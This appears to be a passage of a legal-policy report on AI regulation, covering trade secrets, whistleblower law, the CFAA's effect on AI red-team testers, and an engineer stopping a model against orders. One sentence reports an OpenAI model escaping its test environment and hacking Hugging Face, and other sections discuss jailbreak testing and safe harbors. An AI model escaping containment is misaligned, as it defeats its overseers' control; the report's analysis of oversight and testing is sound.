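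Margoni and King focus mainly on the summary of training data that the Act requires developers to publish. They doubt that a large collection of public web pages can itself be a trade secret, although the method for selecting those pages might be. Judge Bernal had similar doubts about xAI's datasets. Margoni and King also cite a Polish procurement case, *Antea Polska*, in which the Court of Justice held that public bodies may not accept a bidder's secrecy claim without checking it.

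The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling helps the Commission in a dispute over confidential inspection. The Court treated disclosure to an authority as a way of protecting the secret, so a developer could not easily argue that showing weights to the AI Office would destroy their value. The ruling does not directly settle disputes under the AI Act, because it concerned a person's right to information about a decision based on their own data.

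Having an authority review secrecy claims has two weaknesses. Margoni and King warn that the review could become a bottleneck if the authority has too few staff. The AI Office would also be judging secrecy claims in its own investigations, where it may want the information disclosed. A developer could ask a court to correct a bad decision, but would need to act before the secret became public.

### Source code in trade agreements

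International trade agreements may also restrict what regulators can demand. Software companies have long worried that governments would require them to hand over source code in return for market access, and then pass it to local competitors. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) therefore forbids member countries from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software from another member country.

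The USMCA still lets a regulator or court obtain the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided there are safeguards against unauthorized disclosure. This exception would probably cover an inquiry into a particular incident. It less clearly covers Senator Warner's bill, which would require access to every covered model before release. If the bill applied to a Canadian developer such as Cohere, Canada could object that routine access was a condition for distributing software and not part of a specific investigation.

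Article 207 of the EU–UK trade agreement has a broader ban and different exceptions. It forbids each side from requiring access to source code owned by the other side's companies, whether or not access is a condition of sale. It allows demands by courts, competition authorities, and regulators that protect the safety of users online. The agreement's general exceptions, for purposes such as public security, may also permit access. An AI Act investigation into a British chatbot that endangers its users would fit these exceptions better than a routine check of a British company's hiring software.

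Model weights probably fall outside both bans, so a regulator would not need an exception to inspect them. Source code consists of instructions that people can read and edit, and weights do not. Under the USMCA, an algorithm is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem, and the agreement covers it only if it is expressed in source code. The Commission's implementing regulation also lists weights and source code separately. A developer could reply that weights now serve the function that source code used to serve, so protecting only source code would defeat the purpose of the clause. That argument stretches the wording of the existing agreements, though it might persuade negotiators to write a new one.

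The EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025, and the UK's trade agreement with India, signed that July, also restrict forced access to source code but preserve some access for regulators. Neither helps OpenAI or Anthropic against the Commission, because the EU and the United States have no trade treaty with a source-code clause. Even where such a clause applies, the company usually has to persuade its own government to bring the complaint.

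## OpenAI's exit agreements and the law on whistleblowers

A regulator with the power to inspect an AI system still has to know what to ask for, and often only the developer's employees can tell it. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising never to criticize the company and risking the equity they had earned. Federal law protects employees who report suspected violations to the government, but it often does not protect those who report dangers that break no law or who go to the press.

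### What departing employees had to sign

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement on the news site Vox. According to her article, as quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

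Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The agreement would have restricted him far more than trade-secret law does. A former employee who calls a company careless about safety may reveal no secret, but would still break a promise not to criticize it. OpenAI could also make a credible threat without winning a lawsuit, because it controlled his equity.

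Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then reported that Altman's signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity. On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A commenter in *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so. Piper was confident that the company had widely retracted it. Former employees still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

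In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specifics in the accompanying press coverage. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Confidentiality duties may explain why the signatories gave so little detail, but outsiders could not tell whether they did.

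### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Anonymous whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They described it in a July 1, 2024 letter to the agency's chair, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter, published in Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024), alleged that OpenAI had required employees to give up government whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

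The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. A company can break the rule even if its contract never stopped anyone from reporting. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's past agreements and review its efforts to correct them (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, 2024). Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" (Grassley, 2024). OpenAI said it had already removed the ban on criticism from its departure process.

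### The conditions of the federal immunity

An employee who reports a problem to the government may have to reveal a trade secret to explain it. *Immunity from Liability for Confidential Disclosure of a Trade Secret* (U.S. Congress, 2016), a section of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, gives employees immunity for doing so in confidence. Federal law had previously exempted reports of suspected violations only if they went to a government body with authority over the violation. The new immunity, in section 1833(b) of the criminal code, has no such requirement and also applies to state trade-secret law.

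The immunity has several conditions, which PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* reproduces:

- **In confidence.** The employee cannot publish the secret or give it to someone who is free to publish it.
- **To an official or a lawyer.** The official can work for the federal government, a state or a local government, and the employee can reach the official "directly or indirectly". Any attorney qualifies.
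- **Solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.** The employee does not have to be right that someone broke the law. But an employee who also uses the secret to help a competitor has a second purpose, and loses the immunity.

A separate provision lets a whistleblower who sues over retaliation use the trade secret in court if the filings are under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts with employees, contractors and consultants, or refer to a reporting policy that does. PolicyRisk explains that an employer that omits this notice cannot recover extra damages or attorney's fees if it later sues that worker under the federal act.

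The immunity covers only trade-secret claims. It does not stop the employer from firing the employee. It also does not expressly bar a suit for breach of contract, although a judge might refuse to enforce a contract that forbids reporting a crime.

### Three employees with something to report

Suppose a finance manager at an AI developer learns that executives told investors a model had passed a safety test it had failed. She sends the test report to the SEC in confidence. She meets every condition, even if the test report describes a secret test method. Rule 21F-17 also bars her employer from using a confidentiality agreement to stop her from contacting the SEC.

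A researcher at the same company believes that an unreleased model could escape its test environment, as one of OpenAI's did before it hacked Hugging Face. He tells the National Security Agency. He has spoken in confidence to a federal official, but if no law forbids building or testing such a model, he has not reported a suspected violation, so the immunity does not protect him. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing whistleblower law would protect a private employee in his position from dismissal.

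State safety laws may help the researcher indirectly. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the company promised secure testing in its framework and skipped it, the researcher can report a suspected violation of California law, and the federal immunity applies. He could also show the documents to a lawyer to find out whether the company broke that promise. If the framework is vague, a violation is harder to identify.

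A wider range of dangerous conduct could become illegal if Congress passes one of the bills described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet federal safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block releases. An employee who knew that a model fell short of those standards would then have a violation to report.

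Suppose an engineer gives a journalist test results showing that her employer's model helps beginners make a biological weapon. However serious the danger, she has no immunity, because she has not disclosed the results in confidence to an official or a lawyer. She might argue that she reached officials "indirectly" through the newspaper, but a published disclosure is not confidential. She would do better to argue that a bare test result is not a trade secret, because competitors gain little from knowing it. Even if that argument succeeds, her employer can still fire her and sue her for breach of contract.

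### Taking documents as proof

Officials are more likely to believe a whistleblower who has documents, but the immunity protects disclosing a secret and does not mention taking it. It also expressly does not protect unlawful access to material, such as breaking into a restricted system. An employee who copies files may therefore be liable for the copying even if the disclosure is protected.

In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's lawsuit against an employee, Loftus, who had carried documents out of the office. Loftus said he had given them to his lawyer to report unlawful conduct. The judge could not tell from the complaint which documents he had taken, or whether he planned to use them for anything else. An employee may therefore have a good defense and still have to pay for the early stages of a lawsuit.

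Courts also consider how much an employee took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment against a whistleblower who had copied nearly 11 gigabytes of her employer's files. The court left open whether public policy could ever excuse breaking a confidentiality agreement to report fraud, but said that an employee relying on such an exception would have to show that she reasonably needed the documents for her claim. New Jersey's supreme court was more sympathetic to the employee in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), a discrimination case. It held that the company could punish an executive for copying personnel files but not for her lawyer's use of one of them in her lawsuit.

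These cases suggest that an employee of an AI company should take the few pages that show the problem and give them only to a lawyer or an official. Copying model weights would be very hard to justify, since an inspector could demand access to them later.

### Why employers want confidentiality

AI developers have good reason to worry about copied files. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded thousands of pages about the company's AI systems to a personal account while working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing Li of copying confidential files while planning to join OpenAI.

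A security team that sees a large download cannot tell at first whether the person responsible is a thief or a whistleblower. Confidentiality rules let the team investigate before the files reach a competitor or a foreign government. They also keep unfixed weaknesses in a model's safeguards from becoming public.

However, these reasons justify much less than OpenAI's old agreement required. A rival gains nothing from a former employee's opinion that managers ignore safety. A confidential report to a federal agency carries less risk of theft than publication, partly because officials who leak trade secrets can go to prison. A developer could protect its secrets with a contract that bans disclosing them to competitors and the public but clearly allows reports to government.

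### California's protections and the federal bill

SB 53 protects some employees who report a model that is dangerous but lawful. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against one who does. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the limits of that group ambiguous. A safety researcher who sees an alarming email is probably covered, but a salesperson who sees the same email may not be.

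LawAI notes that California's older whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency or within the company. SB 53 therefore matters most for dangers that break no law, but it covers only catastrophic ones. It would not protect a researcher who feared that a model would injure ten people, because its threshold is more than 50.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Grassley introduced in 2025 with senators from both parties, would lower that threshold by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, the standard that already applies to federal employees. The table compares the two with the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive.

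| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Workers, job applicants, shareholders, contractors and contractors' staff |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law, and failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
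| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies |
| The press | Not protected | Not protected | Protected in limited circumstances |

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company. The developer must update the employee every month and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Employers must also give employees written notice of their rights every year and have them acknowledge it, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*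 (2025) explains.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the federal bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which could cause problems in court. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defense. The bill also leaves out violations of state law, although states have passed most of the AI safety rules whose violation an employee might report.

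The bill also does not fully deal with the threat that OpenAI used. It would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it would not forbid the company to write one that frightens employees into silence. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and to say explicitly that compensation includes equity. The bill offers double back pay, but courts have not settled whether that covers unvested shares. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

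People who test models for outside organizations may have no protection, because the bill covers a developer's employees and independent contractors but not the staff of a separate evaluator. That gap will matter more if developers hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, a White House deadline reported by Hashim and colleagues.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. MeriTalk reported that the House approved its defense bill on July 22 while the Senate's version was stalled. The protections were still proposals in late August. Grassley's original bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

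### Proving retaliation

Legal protection for whistleblowers is of little use to an employee who cannot prove why the company fired her. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it had fired him for warning that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

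Outsiders cannot settle either dispute from the timing. Under the federal bill, an employee would need to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, even if the company had other reasons. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, as California already does under some of its labor laws. The company could still rebut the presumption with evidence, which it can produce more easily than a former employee who has lost access to her email.

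### Going public under EU law

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations. Employees can report to their employer or go directly to an authority, including through a confidential channel the AI Office opened in November 2025. They need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can also go public if an authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

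An engineer in Paris who gave a journalist the biological-weapon results might therefore keep her protection. She would need to show that the danger was imminent and that the company had probably breached the AI Act, for instance by failing to reduce a systemic risk. She would also need reasonable grounds to think that revealing the results was necessary to expose the breach. If she met these conditions, disclosing any trade secret would be lawful, and she would not be liable for taking the documents unless she had committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get them.

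The EU's whistleblower directive may not help with an unreleased model, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. The EU's trade-secrets directive offers a second defense, for people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the public interest. Misconduct can be lawful, so this defense could cover more disclosures than the American immunity does. But it protects the engineer only from a trade-secret claim, so she could still lose her job.

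An engineer in San Francisco who reported to the EU's AI Office would have less protection. The immunity in American trade-secret law covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials and does not mention foreign ones. Her employer could sue her in California for giving the secret to European regulators, even though those regulators could have demanded the same documents from the company.

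## Computer misuse law, outside testers and employees who disable systems

Computer misuse law adds to trade-secret law's limits on disclosure by restricting how people may access an AI system and whether they may stop it. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986 to deal with hackers, but it could also apply to a researcher who tests a model without the developer's consent, or to an engineer who switches one off because it seems dangerous. In both cases, the result depends mostly on whether the owner gave permission, and a good motive makes little difference.

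### Access and damage

Two offenses in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* matter most. A person commits the access offense by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or going beyond the access they have, and obtaining information that way. The offense covers practically every computer connected to the internet. The maximum sentence for a first offense is normally one year, but it rises to five if the offender acted for profit, furthered another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

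A person commits the damage offense by knowingly sending a program, code or command and, as a result, intentionally causing damage without authorization. The statute defines damage as any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. An engineer who makes Claude unreachable for an hour has impaired its availability, even if the weights are untouched and the service comes back unchanged.

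A first offender can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison if the damage causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year, threatens public health or safety, or affects ten or more computers. Losses include revenue lost while a service is down, so losses from an outage of a popular model would pass $5,000 almost immediately. The victim can also sue.

An employee with a valid password can commit the damage offense, because it requires unauthorized damage, not unauthorized access. The CFAA also punishes reckless and accidental damage, but only by people who accessed the system without authorization, so such an employee who crashes a model by mistake commits none of these offenses.

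### How Van Buren narrowed the access offense

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a license-plate database at the request of an acquaintance who had promised him about $5,000 and was secretly working with the FBI. Van Buren's password was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, and he received an 18-month sentence.

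In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court sided with Van Buren. It held that the offense of exceeding authorized access covers people who enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not people who use the access they have for a forbidden purpose. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X does not commit this offense by opening Folder Y to write a résumé for a competitor, but would commit it by getting into Folder X.

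In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as limits on access, or whether contracts and workplace policies do too. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021), welcomed the ruling as good for security researchers but found the footnote confusing, because he thought the decision had just answered that question. The footnote matters to people who test AI models because a developer's terms of service are a contract.

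### Terms of service and account bans

Suppose a researcher opens an ordinary account with an AI developer and sends thousands of prompts to test whether the model will help someone build a weapon. The developer's terms forbid trying to bypass the model's safeguards. After *Van Buren*, she has a strong argument that breaking this rule is not hacking, because the developer gave her access to the service and she used it through the normal interface.

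Her argument is especially strong in California. The Ninth Circuit has repeatedly rejected the theory that anyone who breaks a company's computer-use policy violates the CFAA, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute filed in a case about social-media research.

A developer can weaken an outside tester's legal position by closing her account. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who were studying misinformation on its platform. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company's access was unauthorized when it kept collecting data after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet address. A banned tester who came back under a new name would face the same argument. A developer can therefore turn a dispute over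 its terms into a possible criminal matter by telling the tester to stay out, even without a good reason.

In May 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety. SC Magazine reported that, with a narrow exception, prosecutors will also not charge people with exceeding authorized access on the basis of a breach of contract or policy.

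This policy fits some kinds of AI testing better than others. A prompt that makes a model reveal another customer's data exposes a security flaw. A hiring model that marks down older applicants is unfair and perhaps illegal, but that is hard to call a security vulnerability. A model that gives dangerous laboratory advice falls in between. The policy has no effect on civil suits, as Mondaq points out, and a later administration could withdraw it.

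### Two attempts to protect AI testers

Researchers also worry about the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one already covers security research. Researchers asked for another for testing AI models for bias and other trustworthiness problems.

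The Librarian of Congress refused a copyright exemption for the research in October 2024. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important but found that the obstacles came mainly from the platforms' own terms and account rules, which an exemption would not remove. It suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Testers still depend on the developer's permission, although the refusal did not make AI testing illegal.

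Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed in a March 2024 paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, that developers give that permission in advance through two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report what they find responsibly. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. An independent body could vet applicants to keep out criminals posing as researchers, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

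The technical commitment would probably help more. AI developers seldom sue researchers, but they can suspend a researcher's account in seconds, cutting off her access to the system she is studying. If she opens another account, she takes on the legal risk described in *Power Ventures*.

Developers have since adopted mostly narrower measures. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid selected outsiders to look for prompts that defeat their models' safeguards. These testers have the owner's authorization, so the CFAA is no obstacle, but the developer chooses who takes part, what they test and often what they may publish. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws, issued a standard safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it treats good-faith testing of its own systems as authorized and relaxes conflicting terms of service. The safe harbor does not protect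 people who test the models of companies that have not adopted it.

### X Corp.'s suit against its critics

X Corp., Elon Musk's social-media company, has tested how far an owner can use these laws against outsiders who publish unwelcome findings. In July 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech and misinformation on the platform, then called Twitter. For one report, CCDH used an automated tool to collect 9,615 public posts from ten accounts that Musk had reinstated, and estimated that those accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. CCDH had also searched posts through Brandwatch, a commercial analysis service, using a login that belonged to another nonprofit.

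X Corp. argued that collecting the posts, known as scraping, broke its terms of service, and that using the borrowed login violated the CFAA. It sought at least tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising. Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case in March 2024. He wrote in the *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

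The contract claim failed because advertisers had reacted to what CCDH published, not to the scraping. A company that seeks damages for harm to its reputation has to meet the constitutional standard for defamation, and X Corp. had carefully avoided alleging that the reports were defamatory. At the hearing, X Corp. offered to add the costs of staff time and new defenses against scraping to its claimed losses. Judge Breyer did not believe anyone could have foreseen such costs from a search for ten users' public posts.

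The CFAA claim failed for lack of a recognized loss. Judge Breyer relied on a passage in *Van Buren* that ties damage and loss to technological harms, such as corrupted files. X Corp. had spent money on an investigation and lawyers, but nobody had corrupted or deleted any data, and the servers that CCDH had searched belonged to Brandwatch. Judge Breyer did not decide whether logging in with someone else's password was unauthorized access, so this part of the ruling offers little reassurance to an AI auditor who borrows a customer's account.

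X Corp. appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case in September 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned the claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. If the judges agree with Judge Breyer, an AI developer will find it hard to recover damages for sales it lost because a tester published an accurate but embarrassing result.

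The civil-liberties groups want the court to go further and hold that a ban on scraping is unenforceable against journalists and researchers who collect public information to inform the public. They rely on a California rule that lets judges refuse to enforce a contract term when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. An AI auditor could try to extend this argument to a model's answers, but it would be harder to win because the model produces them on request for one customer and they were never public.

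Even a weak lawsuit can discourage research. Judge Breyer cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers, who reported that more than 100 studies of X had been canceled, delayed or redirected. Over half of those interviewed feared that the company would sue them.

### When an audit looks like copying

Judge Breyer contrasted CCDH's small collection with commercial scraping that sends so many requests it slows a website down. Some AI audits also require a very large number of requests. An auditor testing whether a model treats job applicants differently based on their names might send 200,000 prompts that differ only in the name, and store every answer.

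Like an auditor, a competitor trying to distill the model sends huge numbers of systematic prompts and keeps the answers. If a developer's software flags that pattern, it may flag both. The developer has little commercial reason to investigate whether a flagged user is an auditor, because losing one customer through a wrongful suspension would hurt it less than the part of its lead it could lose by missing a competitor.

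Whom the terms affect depends on their wording. A ban on using the answers to train a competing model affects the competitor but not most auditors, while a ban on automated collection of answers affects both. OpenAI's terms have included both kinds of ban.

Heavy querying is unlikely to be a crime by itself. An auditor who pays for each query and respects the developer's limits is using capacity that the developer chose to sell, so she probably causes no unauthorized damage. The legal risk grows if she uses many accounts to get around a limit or a ban. Developers could reduce this risk by letting auditors register first, state how many queries they need and promise not to train a model on the answers.

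British researchers face a similar difficulty because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 criminalizes unauthorized access and contains no public-interest defense for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they respect certain safeguards. Such a defense would be more dependable than the American charging policy because courts would have to apply it regardless of what prosecutors preferred. But a defense written for vulnerability research might not cover auditors looking for discrimination.

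### The conviction of Davis Lu

Employees rarely need to break into their employer's systems, so the damage offense is the greater legal risk for them. Davis Lu worked as a software developer for the power-management company Eaton from 2007 to 2019. After a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access, he planted code that crashed the company's servers and deleted colleagues' profiles, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. He also wrote what prosecutors called a kill switch, which would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account in Active Directory, its list of user accounts. The code's name was an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

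The code took effect on September 9, 2019, when Eaton put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. Thousands of users worldwide lost access. Eaton's investigators estimated the losses at more than $360,000, and the company needed over a year to remove all his code, according to Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer’s Systems* (2025).

A federal jury in Ohio convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, an offense that carries up to ten years in prison. In August, Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years, followed by three years of supervised release. She postponed deciding how much he must repay, according to *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio.

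### An engineer who stops a model against orders

Lu acted secretly, out of resentment, and in a way that would hurt the company if it got rid of him. A different case would be an engineer whose job includes starting and stopping a hosted model. She sees that attackers are using it to break into hospitals. Her manager tells her to leave it running while the company investigates. She stops it anyway and tells everyone what she has done, and the company restores the service two hours later.

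Her conduct is morally very different from Lu's, but prosecutors could charge her with the same offense, which does not require malice. She knowingly sent a command, she meant to make the model unavailable, and her manager had told her not to. Her reasons might persuade a prosecutor to drop the case or a judge to impose a light sentence, but they do not give her the company's permission.

She could argue that she was authorized to stop the model because the company had given her the technical power to do so. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Thomas* (2017). Michael Thomas, who managed computer systems for a Texas software company, deleted files and disabled backups before quitting. He said that deleting files was a routine part of his job. The Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction because permission to delete some files for his work did not extend to sabotaging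 the system.

That decision came before *Van Buren*, and a lawyer for the engineer would argue that the gates test should now apply to damage as well. The wording of the CFAA weighs against this, because *Van Buren* relied on the statute's special definition of exceeding authorized access, which the damage offense does not use. The gates test would also work badly for damage, since it would let any administrator with a password destroy anything they could access with it.

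Small changes in the facts could alter the engineer's position.

| What the engineer does | Likely position under the damage offense |
|---|---|
| Stops the model under a written rule that lets staff on duty do so | No offense, even if she misjudges the danger |
| Stops it when no rule or instruction covers the situation | Uncertain, and dependent on what her job normally allows |
| Stops it after her manager tells her to leave it running | Probably damage without authorization |
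| Refuses to restart it after it fails by itself | Probably no offense, because she sent no command |

The company could fire her in the last three cases, and perhaps in the first. It can also easily remove the criminal risk by writing down who may stop a model, on what grounds, and whether a manager can overrule them. A general promise in a published safety framework to halt dangerous models would probably not be enough, because the company is telling the public what it will do without authorizing any particular employee to do it.

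There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the owner. The engineer may be wrong, and hospitals may be using the same model to read scans or manage their records. If every worried employee could lawfully stop a system that millions of people rely on, one person's mistake could do great harm. The law deals much less well with an owner who mistakenly keeps a dangerous model running. If the model serves the military, an engineer who disables it could also face a heavier charge under national-defense sabotage laws.

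### What the government exemption covers

Government agencies can sometimes act without the owner's permission. The U.S. Code exempts "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of federal, state or local law-enforcement agencies and U.S. intelligence agencies. In April 2021, a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without first asking the owners.

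The FBI had a warrant, and the exemption would not have protected it without that or similar legal authority. The exemption keeps the CFAA from criminalizing lawful government work, but it does not authorize an agency to enter or disable a model. It also excludes foreign agencies, so European Commission investigators need the developer's consent to examine a model on American servers. The developer has a strong reason to consent because refusing could lead to a fine.

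The engineer cannot use the exemption simply because she believes the government would want the model stopped. Her position would be better if the FBI had asked her to stop it as part of a lawful operation. But an agency with that authority would normally give its order to the company, which would then tell its staff.

### Why necessity is a weak defense

The engineer's remaining argument is necessity, the old rule that a person may break the law to prevent a greater harm. It is unclear whether she could raise it. The CFAA does not contain a necessity defense, and in a 2001 case about a medical-marijuana cooperative in Oakland, the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognize one that Congress did not write into a statute.

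Lower federal courts have nevertheless set out conditions for the necessity defense. *United States v. Schoon* (1991) concerned protesters who disrupted a tax office in Tucson. The Ninth Circuit required defendants to show that they chose the lesser evil, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected their act to prevent it, and had no legal alternative. The protesters lost because obstructing a tax office could not by itself end American policy in El Salvador.

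The engineer has a better case on that point, because stopping the model directly cuts off the attackers who are using it. She will have more trouble showing that she had no legal alternative. She could have gone to a more senior manager or called the FBI, and a confidential report to the government would have carried much less legal risk. Her case would be strongest if the attack was endangering patients within minutes and nobody with authority would answer the phone. An engineer who stops a model because it might become uncontrollable next year would almost certainly fail, even if her fear was well founded.

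State courts are sometimes more open to the necessity defense. Ken Ward, a climate activist, closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016. The trial judge did not let him argue necessity, but a state appeals court ruled in 2019 that the jury should have heard the defense. The ruling let Ward present the defense to a jury but did not acquit him, and it would not bind a federal judge hearing a CFAA case.

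## Data centers as critical infrastructure, and sabotage law

The oil pipeline that Ken Ward closed is critical infrastructure. The United Kingdom extended that status to data centers in September 2024. As of late August 2026, the United States had not given them their own category. Critical infrastructure status can make information about a site's security harder to obtain, and it gives officials a reason to keep the site running, but it does not prevent inspections or shutdown orders.

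### What designation changes

British ministers gave data centers the same status as energy and water systems. The change gave operators a dedicated team of officials and priority help from the security agencies in an emergency, but it created no new crime and imposed no legal duties. Ministers later proposed duties in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill of November 2025. The bill would require larger data centers to make an initial report of a serious incident within 24 hours, and would allow a minister to direct an operator to act against a threat to national security.

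A US House subcommittee on cybersecurity considered a similar step in April 2026. MeriTalk reported that all the witnesses agreed Congress should copy the British designations. The US government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and a data center can fall under several of them, including information technology and communications. Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee complained that this leaves nobody clearly in charge when someone attacks a data center, according to ClearanceJobs. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) recommends a seventeenth sector under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps companies defend their networks.

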